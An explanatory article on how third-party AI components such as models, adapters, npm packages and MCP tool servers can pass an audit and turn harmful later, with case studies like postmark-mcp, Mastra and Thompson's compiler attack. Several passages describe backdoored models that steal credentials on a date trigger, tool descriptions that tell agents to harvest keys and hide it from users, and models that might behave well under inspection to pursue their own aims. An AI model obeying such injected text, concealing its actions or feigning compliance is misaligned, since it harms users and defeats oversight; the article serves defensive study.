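# Third-party AI components that pass inspection and turn harmful later

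## How a component can pass inspection and do harm later

An artificial intelligence (AI) system usually contains parts from many makers. For example, a company that wants an AI assistant for its programmers usually downloads a language model instead of training one, adds software that outsiders maintain, and connects the result to services that other firms run. A third-party component is any part of an AI system that someone other than the system's operator makes or runs, such as a model, a dataset, a software package, a plugin or a tool server. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance from the cyber security agencies of eight countries, covers data, models, software, hardware and outside services, and warns that an attacker could exploit weaknesses in any of them.

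A one-time audit, in which an operator inspects a component before admitting it and never checks it again, shows how the component looked and behaved that day. Such an audit can miss delayed activation, which is harmful behaviour that is absent during the inspection and appears later. Proposals for auditing AI developers already link confidence to how long an audit lasts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) associates "limited assurance" with an audit that typically lasts a few weeks, but requires an engagement of several years with continuous monitoring for "high assurance".

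### A coding agent and the people who can change it

Suppose a company builds a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read requests, edit files, run commands and report what it did. The company assembles the agent from an open-weight model, an adapter, some packages, two tool servers and an editor extension.

The model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these numbers, and nobody can read them the way a programmer reads code. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The company downloads a checkpoint, a file that holds the weights at one point in the model's history, and the publisher cannot change that copy afterward. But the publisher can upload a different file under the same name. According to Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub*, the documentation of a widely used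 model library, the download tool fetches the latest version unless the user asks for a particular one. A company that downloads the model again whenever it rebuilds its agent may therefore run weights it never inspected.

If the company had rented a closed model, it would have even less control. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) points out that a provider can change the weights, instructions or safety filters behind a general model name without notice, and recommends using the name of a dated, fixed version instead. The effects of such changes can be large. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) cites a test of recognising prime numbers in which results for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by as much as 60% between their March and June 2023 versions.

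An adapter is a small extra set of weights that specialises a larger model, here for the company's programming language. Its author may have no connection to the model's publisher. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) note that anyone can upload an adapter or a retrained model to a public repository, and that users routinely adopt them based on reported benchmark scores.

Packages are bundles of reusable code that programmers install from a public registry. The npm registry for JavaScript holds more than 3.57 million of them. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* that anyone who installs an average npm package implicitly trusts 79 packages from other people, so a company that picks a handful receives many more. About 2.2% of packages carry installation scripts, which npm runs automatically, with the user's full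 rights, before the developer calls any of the package's code. A maintainer, or a thief who takes over the maintainer's account, can publish a new version at any time. The company may receive that version at its next installation unless it has specified the exact version it accepts.

A tool server is a program that offers tools to an AI agent, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) describes three roles in MCP. The host is the application the user sees, which contains the language model; the client is the part of the host that maintains a connection to the server; and the server supplies the tools. For each tool, the server sends a name, a specification of the inputs and a tool description, which is text that describes what the tool does. The model uses this text as guidance when deciding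 which tool to call. A server's owner can therefore change what the agent does by rewording a description, without altering any program on the machines of the company that uses the agent.

One of the company's two tool servers queries a database and runs on the company's own computers. Like many tool servers, it came as a package. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) notes that an attacker who compromises such a package, or any of its dependencies, can plant a backdoor in the server. The other server looks up documentation and runs on a vendor's computers. The company never has a copy of its code, and the vendor can replace that code between requests. The official Model Context Protocol specification allows a server's list of tools to change over time. It recommends but does not require that servers offering change notices send them.

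Public records do not show whether a server's tool definitions have changed since it was inspected. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected the records of all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026 and found that the registry stores summaries and network addresses but not tool definitions. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed something they advertised, and 4.2% had moved to a different host while keeping their name. Kraishan did not run or contact the servers, and a move may only mean a new hosting company, but requests then go to a machine that no earlier audit covered.

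The last component is the extension, which puts the agent inside the programmers' editor. Visual Studio Code's *Extension runtime security* states that an extension has the same permissions as the editor, so it can read and write files, use the network and start other programs. The user confirms trust in a publisher once, at the first installation, and the editor can then update extensions automatically. The extension store repeats the audit, though the company does not, by scanning every update for malware before releasing it. Since June 2026 the editor has also waited two hours before automatically installing a newly published version, which GitHub (2026) describes as a safety buffer. Ramel (2026) reports that the delay does not apply to trusted publishers, including Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI.

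### What an audit can consist of

The problems an auditor can find depend first on the access they have. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish several kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and observe outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's weights and internal activity, and retrain the model. Outside-the-box access adds information about how the developer made the system, including source code, documentation, training data and internal test results.

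The company in the example has white-box access to its model and adapter, but it may know little about the data they were trained on. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts training data and the training process as part of white-box access, so the company does not meet that stricter definition. It does have its own agent's logs of every instruction and tool call, which outside auditors often lack. It has only black-box access to the remote tool server.

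Reading code without running it works well for packages, extensions and the local tool server. An auditor, or a program that searches for suspicious patterns, can examine every branch, including one that would run only next year. Purpose is harder to judge, because the same command can start an ordinary build script or give an attacker control of the machine. Guo and colleagues call this the gap between capability and intent. They tested 11 detection tools on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless packages. Individual tools caught from 44% to nearly 99% of the malicious packages. About half of the packages flagged by the tool most prone to false alarms were harmless.

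An auditor can run a component in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage, and record which files it opens and which machines it contacts. This gives evidence of how the component behaves rather than how it looks, but only for one run, on one date, with the inputs the auditor happened to supply.

Auditors most commonly check a model by sending it questions or tasks and scoring the results. This requires only black-box access, so it works even on a rented model. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that such testing is unreliable for finding backdoors. They also object that there are far too many possible inputs to cover, so auditors have to guess which ones matter.

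Examining weights takes more access and more skill. An auditor may study the weights directly, compare them with the original model's, or record internal activity while the model runs. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, gave identical prompts to a clean model and a backdoored copy and looked for internal features that differed. This stage of their method needed both the clean model and prompts containing the trigger, and an ordinary buyer may have neither. One of the checks in *SilentCall* requires the auditor to train a harmless model using the suspect model's own training recipe. Pallakonda and colleagues consider that feasible for operators of model libraries but not for ordinary users.

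Whether deeper access is worthwhile seems to depend on what the auditor is looking for. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an auditing exercise in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. In the paper's own experiments, internal access was decisive for detecting answers that a developer had swapped, but more data and computing power helped more than access did in measuring unfairness between two groups. None of the experiments involved searching for a backdoor, so the results apply only loosely to that task.

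Checking a component's origin means establishing who made it and whether the file is the one they released. The basic tool is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing a single character of the file produces a different hash. A company can therefore pin a component by recording the hash of the version it inspected and accepting no other. A digital signature also shows that the holder of a particular key approved the file. Provenance adds a verifiable record of who made the component, from what and by what process. NCSC New Zealand warns that hashes and signatures verify a file against its source but do not detect changes that someone made before publication. If the publisher of the company's adapter planted a backdoor in it, the signature would still be valid.

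### Three causes of delayed activation

A component can turn harmful without changing if its harmful behaviour starts only on a trigger, which may be a date, an input or a circumstance. A backdoor is behaviour that someone deliberately planted in a model or program and that appears only when its trigger is present. Mahmoud and colleagues list rare words, innocuous phrases, writing styles, passwords and contextual conditions among the possible triggers for language models. A time bomb is program code that stays inactive until a set date or for a set time. Dates can also act as triggers in models. Pallakonda and colleagues trained an experimental agent that handled requests correctly until the date in its instructions reached a chosen year, after which it also sent out the user's credentials. The agent's file never changed, so its hash would have matched throughout its use.

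In a change after approval, often called a "rug pull", the component is harmless when inspected. Once users have accepted it, its publisher, or someone who has taken the publisher's place, replaces it with a harmful version. MITRE's *AI Supply Chain Rug Pull*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, explains that this appeals to attackers because people often scrutinise a component most closely when they first consider adopting it. In the example, the remote tool server is the most exposed, because its vendor can change it without sending the company any file. The downloaded model is the least exposed, provided the company keeps the copy it inspected.

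The remaining cause is that users change the component after inspection. Companies often compress a model to run it on cheaper hardware, commonly by quantization, which stores each weight with less precision. They also fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples, and attach adapters. Each step produces a model that the auditor did not inspect, and an attacker may have designed the original to become harmful only after such a change. The eight-country guidance recommends compression and fine-tuning as cleaning steps because both can disrupt malware hidden in the weights, but they can also leave the company with a model that nobody has tested.

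Tools can also become dangerous in combination. A post on the official Model Context Protocol blog (2026) describes a demonstration that involved a calendar server, a tool for running code and a calendar entry containing an attacker's instructions. Language models cannot reliably distinguish such instructions from the user's own. The post concludes that the risk lies in the whole session rather than in any single server. An auditor who approves the company's two tool servers separately will not have examined that risk.

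The table shows which kinds of audit could notice each cause, assuming a competent auditor with the necessary access.

| Kind of audit | Fixed component with a trigger | Change after approval | Harm after the user compresses, retrains or combines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading code | Yes for packages and extensions; no for weights | Yes, if repeated for each version; no for a remote server | Only for tools, if the auditor considers them together |
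| Running it in a sandbox | Only if the trigger occurs during the run | Yes, if repeated | Only if the auditor runs the finished combination |
| Testing a model's answers | Only if a test contains the trigger | Yes, if repeated | Yes, if the auditor tests the finished version |
| Examining weights | Possibly, even without the trigger | Possibly, if repeated on the new file | Possibly |
| Checking origin | Only if the record covers how the maker built it | Yes for files; no for a remote server's code | No; the user's own work changes the hash |

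Repeating an inspection can catch a component that changed after approval if the new version misbehaves openly. But a publisher can also send out an update that contains a backdoor, which leaves the auditor to deal with a hidden trigger as well as a changed file. Repetition helps less when the component stays fixed, because the same weights will tend to give the same answers to the same questions, unless the trigger is a date that has since arrived.

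### Accidents, and models with aims of their own

Components also go wrong later without anyone planning it. An update meant to improve a model can make it worse at some task, and *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* lists quantization, hardware and software versions as further sources of changed behaviour. The eight-country guidance lists low-quality or biased training data separately from data poisoning and describes it as "not an intentional attack".

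A clean test result may be worth less when a fault is deliberate than when it is accidental. An accidental fault has no connection with the auditor's choice of questions, so a large random sample of ordinary use gives a fair estimate of how often the fault will appear. But someone who plants a backdoor can choose a trigger that ordinary use almost never contains, in which case the same sample provides very little evidence that the component is safe. The auditor usually cannot tell in advance which case applies.

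A model might also acquire aims in training that nobody intended, and behave well under inspection in order to pursue them later. This is a separate problem from harm that somebody planted in a third-party component. No outsider chose a trigger or swapped a file, so pinning the model's weights or tracing its publisher would not address the cause. Some tools, particularly examining the model's internal activity, are relevant to both problems.

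## Four answers to whether one audit can be enough

Security engineers disagreed about how far to rely on a single inspection long before coding agents existed, and people who work on AI components have mostly inherited their answers. Some hold that a careful audit of one version is enough if the user keeps that version and reviews every later change. Others reply that no inspection can establish that a component is harmless, so checking has to continue. There is also an old argument that trust should rest on the maker and on a record of how the maker built the component, rather than on inspecting it. The most pessimistic answer is to assume that some components are bad and to limit what they can do.

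### Audit one version, then review the differences

The first answer is most developed in ordinary software. Mozilla's *Cargo Vet* introduces a tool for projects written in Rust, a programming language whose packages are called crates. The tool checks every third-party crate in a project against a list of audits by the project's developers or organisations they trust. If a developer tries to add or update a crate and the list has no audit of that version, the tool blocks the change.

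Mozilla argues that people do not usually audit open-source dependencies because it is too much work, but that successive versions of a crate are often very similar. If a reviewer has vetted one version and finds nothing wrong in the changes to the next, the project can treat the next version as vetted too. This is a kind of induction, in which a series of harmless changes to a harmless version gives a harmless result. It can greatly reduce how much a reviewer has to read. In an example from Mozilla's *Performing Audits*, an update brings in three unvetted versions, and the reviewer has to read 10 changed lines for one crate and 253 for another, but all 2,033 lines of the third.

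Chromium, Google's open-source browser project, also tells its reviewers to read only the differences if another version already has an audit, and the whole crate if none does. Organisations can share audits. According to Legoktm's conference notes, *RustConf 24/Audit Rust dependencies*, the cryptocurrency project Zcash relies on reviews by the team behind Fuchsia, a Google operating system. Fuchsia reviewers can revoke approval by recording that a crate fails a criterion, which overrides any exemption the crate had.

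The induction depends on its starting point. Mozilla's *How it Works* explains that a project can adopt the tool in about five minutes because it exempts all existing dependencies from audit. Mozilla concedes that it may seem odd to review changes to a crate that nobody has inspected, but argues that doing so still protects against future attacks. This seems right for a crate that someone corrupts after the project adopts the tool, but it does not address a time bomb already in the exempted version.

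Users of tool servers can apply the same idea by pinning what a server offers when they first connect to it, which engineers call "trust on first use". Trail of Bits' *Model Context Protocol* presents a security firm's open-source tool that checks a server's tool descriptions, prevents changes to its configuration and requires a person to approve updates.

The protection from pinning depends on exactly what the user pins. Until July 2025, the code editor Cursor tied a user's approval to a tool server's entry in a configuration file rather than to the command inside that entry, so an attacker could swap the command without triggering a new approval request. Cursor now requires new approval after any change, even an added space. In Herkos' *Rug-pull after approval*, the developer of a scanner that compares tool descriptions with a saved copy admits that the scanner would have missed this swap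 because it never reads the command. Pinning descriptions also doesn't prevent changes to a remote server's code.

The case for a single audit is strongest for files that the company holds and a reviewer can read. A company can pin a model's weights as exactly as it pins a package, but nobody can read weights the way they read code, so the initial audit has to rest on much weaker evidence.

### Keep checking, because no inspection proves absence

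Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) makes the opposing case for models. It recommends malware scanning as a first line of defence, but explains that a backdoor in the weights is harder to deal with because it is a response learned in training, with no malicious program for a scanner to recognise.

After a Microsoft team planted a backdoor by altering fewer than ten of a model's neurons, principal researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos said in November 2026 that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe" (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). Scanning can still be useful, and Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can identify such alterations. An auditor who finds a backdoor knows that the model is unsafe, but an auditor who finds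 nothing may have missed one. Microsoft therefore advises users to compare every checkpoint with the model it supposedly derives from, before deployment and after each update.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reached a similar policy through different reasoning. Dempsey, Chawla and colleagues (2011), in *Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) for Federal Information Systems and Organizations*, define continuous monitoring as maintaining an ongoing awareness of security, weaknesses and threats to support an organisation's decisions about risk. They recommend it because systems, their surroundings and the threats to them all change, so an early judgement goes out of date. They use "continuous" to mean often enough to support those decisions, and note that any data collection happens at intervals.

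*Supplemental Guidance on Ongoing Authorization* (Dempsey, Ross and Stine, 2014) explains how a government agency can move from approving a system at a single point in time to approving it on an ongoing basis. A senior official reviews fresh evidence at agreed intervals, or after a significant event, and decides whether the risk of running the system is still acceptable. When automated tools can't supply enough evidence, people have to collect it by hand. For systems whose failure would have a moderate or high impact, the evidence must come from someone independent of the people who build and run them.

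Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, extend this doctrine to AI. They argue that AI systems need repeated testing after release as well as testing before it, because the same input can produce different outputs, laboratory tests leave out much of what real users do, and some models can detect that they are being evaluated. These reasons apply less to ordinary software. The researchers drew on three workshops and 87 papers, and found agreement that monitoring is necessary but few validated methods for doing it. How often to check is still an open question.

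The arguments from Microsoft and NIST support slightly different conclusions. Repeating an audit makes sense if circumstances change. But if a scan cannot find a well-hidden trigger, a later check needs something the earlier one lacked, such as a better detection method, records of real use, or a copy of the original weights to compare against. Advocates of continuous checking should say what that would be for each component. Microsoft's advice partly does this, since an update gives the auditor a new file to compare.

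### Trust the maker and the record of making

Ken Thompson made the classic argument for looking beyond the component in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). His example is a compiler, a program that translates the source code people write into the executable file a computer runs.

Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so each version compiles the source code of the next. Thompson pointed out that a compiler can therefore retain something its source no longer spells out. Once a programmer has defined a new symbol and compiled that definition into the compiler, later versions of the source can use the symbol without defining it.

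Thompson then imagined a compiler with a deliberate flaw. Whenever it translates the Unix login program, it adds a secret password that lets an attacker in. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would soon notice this. So Thompson added a second flaw, which makes the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both flaws into the new compiler. The attacker can now delete every trace from the source. People who rebuild the compiler from the clean source will do so with the corrupted compiler, and the new one will be corrupted too.

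An auditor could read every line of the login program and the compiler and find nothing, because the attack would not be in the source code of either. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." The same attack could be hidden in other programs that handle programs, or in the hardware, where it would be even harder to detect. In the lecture's subtitle, Thompson suggested that it is perhaps more important to trust the people who wrote the software. He ended by arguing that breaking into a computer should carry the same social stigma as breaking into a neighbour's house, which is relevant if security depends on how people behave.

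Thompson also tried the attack. Schneier, in *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, writes that the victim never noticed, even after examining the executable files. David A. Wheeler, in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC)*, gives a different account, based on Thompson's later recollection. A bug made the corrupted compiler grow by one byte every time the victims rebuilt it. They noticed the growth and experimented until the self-copying broke, although Thompson was not sure they ever understood what they had found. Wheeler warns against expecting future attackers to make the same mistake.

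Wheeler developed a defence against this attack, called diverse double-compiling, from a suggestion by Henry Spencer, and presented it in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. Security specialists had long believed that no defence existed. Wheeler accepts that everyone has to trust other people for things such as food and housing, but objects to trust that nobody can independently verify.

The method needs a second compiler from a different source. In the simplest case, suppose a company has an executable compiler A and the source code from which A supposedly came. The test has three steps:

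1. The company translates A's source code with the second compiler, T. The resulting file will usually differ from A, because T generates machine code in its own way, but it should behave as A's source code prescribes.
2. The company uses this new compiler to translate A's source code again.
3. It compares the output with A, bit for bit.

The test is whether c(s, c(s, T)) = A, where s is A's source code and c(s, X) is the result of translating s with compiler X. A must also reproduce itself, so that c(s, A) = A. If A matches its source code, c(s, c(s, T)) and A should be identical files, because c(s, T) and A behave the same way and both have translated s. If A contains Thompson's hidden flaws and T does not contain matching ones, the files will differ.

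The test depends on A being deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input. T can contain flaws, or even malicious code, as long as nothing hidden in it affects this test. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in advance, while the defender can choose T after the attack or write a new one. Wheeler gave a formal proof and applied the method to four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and the widely used GCC. The developers of GNU Mes, a compiler meant as a trustworthy starting point for rebuilding an operating system, later obtained identical files on three versions of Linux. Wheeler welcomes this result but thinks it adds only limited confidence, because the three systems shared many parts.

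Passing Wheeler's test shows that an executable file matches its source code, which makes ordinary code review meaningful again. It does not show that the source code is harmless. Wheeler mentions a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio that quietly inserted code for reporting usage data into the programs it built, which the method would not typically detect.

In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Evron (2009) objected to Wheeler that the chain of trust continues beyond the compiler until someone takes something on blind faith. Wheeler answered that "compiler" can be defined broadly enough to cover many of the other components in that chain. This is a fair answer for software, but Wheeler acknowledged that testing whether two things are the same is fundamentally harder for hardware.

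Wheeler's test is harder to apply to a language model. The nearest equivalent of the model's source code is its training data and training recipe, and the weights correspond to the executable file. A direct equivalent of the test would require someone to repeat the training and obtain the same weights, and someone else to review the data for anything harmful. Few buyers could do either, so in practice they depend on provenance. Papailiopoulos argues that reliable detection requires the original weights for comparison, so users need to know where a model came from and that nobody changed it on the way to them. A record of provenance can expose tampering by an outsider. If the developer planted the backdoor, however, the original weights contain it too, and the buyer has to trust the people who made the model.

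### Assume that some parts are bad

Coffee (2004), in *Reflections on Thompsons Reflections*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from Thompson's lecture. He argues that people should treat important computer systems as fundamentally untrustworthy and guard them with independent limits on what they can do.

The consultant Stephan Schwab makes this case for AI agents in Caimito Agile Life's *A Useful AI Model Can Still Carry a Backdoor* (2026). A model can only produce a request, such as to read a file of passwords. Other software has to carry it out, and the operating system can refuse. Telling a model to protect secrets may influence it, but a restriction on the file holds whatever the model requests. Schwab discusses a demonstration in which a modified model worked normally until a trigger phrase led it to request a command that stole credentials. The theft could succeed only if the agent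 was allowed to run the command and send data out.

The developers of Qubes OS apply the same reasoning to their own work. In a passage that Wheeler quotes, they say they verify the signatures on everything they build from but still build the less trusted parts in sandboxes, because a developer with a valid key might be malicious, acting under a warrant or blackmail, or using a compromised laptop. Pogorelec reports similar advice from Microsoft for agents, including granting only necessary permissions, sandboxing the code that agents write, restricting outbound network traffic, and requiring a person to approve high-impact actions.

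Containment is attractive mainly because it does not require anyone to detect the problem. The same limits apply whether the cause is a backdoor, an accident or a model with aims of its own. But an agent needs some access to be useful. The company in the earlier example wants its agent to edit code, and a backdoored model could write a security weakness into that code without exceeding its permissions. Limits also tend to loosen. Schwab describes an agent whose authority grows "one reasonable request at a time", as each new task requires access to another repository or account. The sandbox is also a component that somebody made, so Thompson's worry applies to it too.

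### Where the four answers are compatible

Most of the people quoted here combine these positions. Papailiopoulos denies that a scan can prove safety and also stresses provenance. The Qubes developers use both signatures and sandboxes. Under NIST's 2014 guidance, an agency cannot begin ongoing authorisation until an official has approved the system after a complete initial review, so continuous monitoring builds on a thorough audit rather than replacing it.

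Even Mozilla's per-version auditing involves new checks for as long as a project's dependencies keep changing. The main difference from NIST's approach is that Mozilla calls for a new check when the component changes, while NIST also allows for one when time has passed or something has happened elsewhere.

The company could therefore pin its model, review the changes in its packages, ask for a record of how the adapter's author trained it, and deny its agent any network access it does not need. The four answers differ mainly on what to do about a component that has passed a careful audit and has not changed since. On the pinning view, the company can stop spending money on it, while on NIST's view the company should check it again at some point. Thompson's argument supports spending the money on finding out who made the component, and Coffee's supports spending it on limiting the damage the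 component could do.

### The questions that divide them

Whether one audit is enough depends largely on whether the component stays the same. A company can ensure that a file it holds stays unchanged, but it can't do this for a remote tool server. Some of the disagreement may come from people having different components in mind, since Mozilla is concerned with packages of source code and NIST with whole systems in operation.

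If the component does stay the same, the value of an audit depends on whether the auditor can find a dormant trigger. In source code, the auditor can at least read the relevant instructions. A clean audit of a pinned model would be very useful if auditors could usually find triggers in weights too, but if they usually cannot, the case for containment is much stronger.

Thompson's lecture raises the question of whether the software that runs is the same as what passed the audit. With compilers, the executable file may not match the audited source code. A company can create a similar mismatch itself by compressing or fine-tuning a model after auditing it.

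Papailiopoulos's remark about the difficulty of detection might apply only to present scanners, or it might apply to any possible scanner. A mathematical proof that some backdoors escape every practical test would seriously weaken the case for relying on audits, even repeated ones. The proof would matter less if its backdoors were unlike those that attackers plant.

Whether one audit is enough also depends on how common the danger is. Microsoft has not seen attackers use its researchers' technique. If hidden triggers turn out to be very rare in the models people download, a company that uses one might prevent more harm by spending its money on package updates than on examining the model repeatedly.

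Finally, continuous checking is worthwhile only if later checks work better than the first, and this is least clear when the model has not changed.

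## Tools, plugins and packages changed after approval

Tools and packages are harder to keep unchanged than a downloaded model because their makers update them often, and users mostly want the updates, which fix bugs and security holes. An attacker who can publish an update to a trusted component doesn't have to get anything harmful past the original inspection.

The danger is older than AI agents. XZ Utils is a set of compression programs that most versions of Linux include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan did useful work on it for about two years, became one of its maintainers, and then put a backdoor into two releases in early 2024. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it that March while investigating why remote logins had become slightly slower. Most users had not yet received the affected releases. An auditor who examined the project and its maintainers a year earlier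 would probably have approved both.

### What a user approves

People who approve a component usually approve a name. The name conveniently stays the same while the maker improves the component, but this also means users can tell little from the name about what they will be running next month.

Users approve a tool server before the client fetches the tool descriptions that the model reads. The client can fetch them again if the server gives notice of a change, and the user may never see either version. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, current clients do not alert users when a tool's definition changes. Kraishan points out that users also get no notice when a server's registry entry moves to a different host.

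The Cursor flaw mentioned earlier (CVE-2025-54136) also came from trusting a name. Programmers often share configuration files through a repository, so anyone who could write to the repository could replace a command that a colleague had approved. Cursor would then run the new command whenever the colleague opened the project. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) demonstrated that an attacker could use this to gain lasting access to the colleague's machine.

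The three researchers, from the security firm Check Point, reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a corrected version on 29 July. The release notes did not mention the flaw, so the researchers tested the new version and confirmed that the fix worked. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) gives the flaw's severity as 7.2 out of 10. The researchers described a demonstration, not an attack on real users.

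### The postmark-mcp package

Two months later a malicious tool server turned up in public use. Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software. In September 2025 a developer uploaded to npm a package called postmark-mcp, which let AI assistants send email through Postmark. Koi, the security firm that discovered the problem, reports that the developer had copied the code from Postmark's own tool server of the same name on GitHub. Postmark denies any involvement and says it had not published its server on npm before the incident. Anyone who looked there for the official version would have found the copy.

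The tool's early versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address outside the user's organisation. These copies could be valuable because an assistant might use such a tool to send invoices or password resets.

Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* compares version 1.0.15 with version 1.0.18 and finds no notable difference other than the added blind copy. An agent would not have noticed the change, because in the published code the list of inputs that the server gave to the model had no field for a blind copy, and version 1.0.18 still reported its version number to clients as 1.0.0. A scanner that compared only tool descriptions and inputs would have found nothing wrong, because the theft took place entirely in the code behind them.

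The package was harmless for about two days, and all its harmless versions appeared in that time. Snyk and The Hacker News both date the first upload to 15 September 2025, and The Hacker News dates version 1.0.16, the first harmful one, to 17 September. Accounts of the case often suggest that the package earned trust over a long time. Koi writes of 15 versions that worked flawlessly, and warns that a tool "can be completely legitimate for months". Snyk's article opens by dating the harmful change to 25 September, but its own timeline has version 1.0.18 on npm by 17 September and the package gone from npm by the 25th.

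The short clean period, with two days of rapid releases under another company's name, looks more like preparation than the work of an honest developer. Koi wonders whether money trouble or an offer from someone else turned an honest developer, which is also possible.

Koi's automated monitoring flagged version 1.0.16 because the package's behaviour had changed. The firm contacted the developer, who did not reply but deleted the package from npm. This stopped new installations but left existing copies running. On 26 September, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, listed the package as malicious from version 1.0.16.

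The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads of the package, the only counted figure for its reach. Not every download represents a user, because automated builds and security scanners also download packages. Koi estimates that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen each day, but presents this as guesswork. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% were in active use, each at a separate organisation, and assumed that each of those 300 organisations sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Some theft seems likely, because the harmful versions were available for about a week and copied every message they sent, but neither Koi nor Snyk names a victim or counts the stolen emails.

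### Harm that arrives through a dependency

A reviewer who read the changes in each new version of postmark-mcp would have seen the added line. The attack on Mastra in June 2026 was harder to see because the harmful code was in a different package.

Mastra is a framework for building AI agents, and its core package has about 4 million downloads a month. On 17 June an attacker published new versions of nearly all of Mastra's packages. Public counts of the affected packages ranged from 80 to 144. Corneci (2026) prefers 142, the figure from Mastra's own repair work, in *A Forgotten Contributor Account Compromised the Entire Mastra npm Package Scope*. The attacker had taken over a former contributor's npm account. The account had been inactive since early 2025 but could still publish every package because nobody had revoked its access.

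The attacker left Mastra's own code alone and added one dependency to each package, easy-day-js, which imitated a popular date library. Microsoft (2026) reports that the first version of easy-day-js appeared at 07:05 UTC on 16 June and contained only the real library's code. A second version, with malware, followed at 01:01 the next morning, and the altered Mastra packages began to appear within 20 minutes. They requested the harmless version or any later compatible one, so npm supplied the newer, harmful version. An auditor who inspected the version named in the request would have seen only clean code.

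The malware ran during installation, even if no one then used the package. It looked for cryptocurrency wallets and gave the attacker continuing access to the machine. Microsoft attributes the attack with high confidence to Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean state group. It observed the group installing another backdoor on high-value targets, which it does not name.

Reading Mastra's public repository would not have revealed the harmful dependency, because the attacker added it only to the packages on npm. Part of the XZ backdoor was likewise present only in the released files. Microsoft identified the Mastra compromise because someone had published the harmful version of the `mastra` package by hand, while Mastra's automated build system had published every earlier version. Corneci notes that the build system produced provenance records but that nothing required them, so the attacker could publish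 without one.

A longer campaign also put malware in the dependencies of harmless packages. Pezo (2026), in *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, calls it PromptMink and links it to Famous Chollima, another North Korean group. The security firm ReversingLabs traced more than 300 versions of 60 packages over seven months. Some of the packages provided working cryptocurrency functions and contained no malware, but they depended on a few packages that stole passwords and other secrets, alongside many well-known libraries.

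One of the harmless packages, a toolkit for the Solana cryptocurrency network, had no harmful dependency until version 1.0.2. When npm removed that dependency on 7 October 2025, the attackers republished the same code under a new name that day and released a version of the toolkit that used it. The toolkit could therefore keep its reputation while the attackers replaced the dependencies that investigators caught. An audit of the toolkit's own code would have found no malware at any stage.

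The packages came with documentation promoting how well they worked, and Pezo suspects it was written for AI coding agents. In February 2026, a change co-written by Anthropic's model Claude Opus brought the malware into an automated cryptocurrency trading program. A coding agent that chooses packages by itself can bring in a component that nobody has ever audited, which is a different problem from a component that changes later.

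### Tool descriptions that change during use

In April 2025, the security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack using a tool that looked innocuous at first. The tool's description then changed to one that led an agent to send a user's WhatsApp messages to an attacker.

*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes an attempt to use a similar method against real projects. The security firm Pillar Security found the campaign in August 2026. Its tool server offered two working tools, one for formatting text and one for summarising it. After a client made three tool calls, the server began returning different text, which told the agent to look for login keys and cloud credentials and to hide this from the user. Pillar confirmed the change by sending the server harmless requests and reading its public source code. The server counted calls separately for each client, so every new auditor would have started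 with the harmless descriptions.

The harmful text was in the server's code from the start, set to appear after the third call, so a hash of that code would have matched throughout. For the user, this was still a change after approval, because the descriptions that guided the model after the third call differed from those the server had offered when the user accepted it.

The attacker tried to spread the server by proposing changes to other people's projects on GitHub. One account submitted 23 proposals within 74 minutes on 10 August. Most would have added the remote server to a project's configuration. When Pillar reviewed them, 19 were closed and four were open, and no project had merged any. Fogel reports no victims.

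As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case in which a changed tool description alone harmed a confirmed victim. The WhatsApp attack was a demonstration, and the theft in postmark-mcp came from a change to code. Kraishan also scanned source code from 14,353 servers for hidden instructions in tool descriptions and found none. Statistically, that result is compatible with at most about four such servers in the group. But the scan could detect only openly worded instructions, and it did not contact running servers, so it would have missed text sent from a vendor's machine. The technique works, but the evidence so far suggests that attackers rarely use it.

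### Skills and extensions

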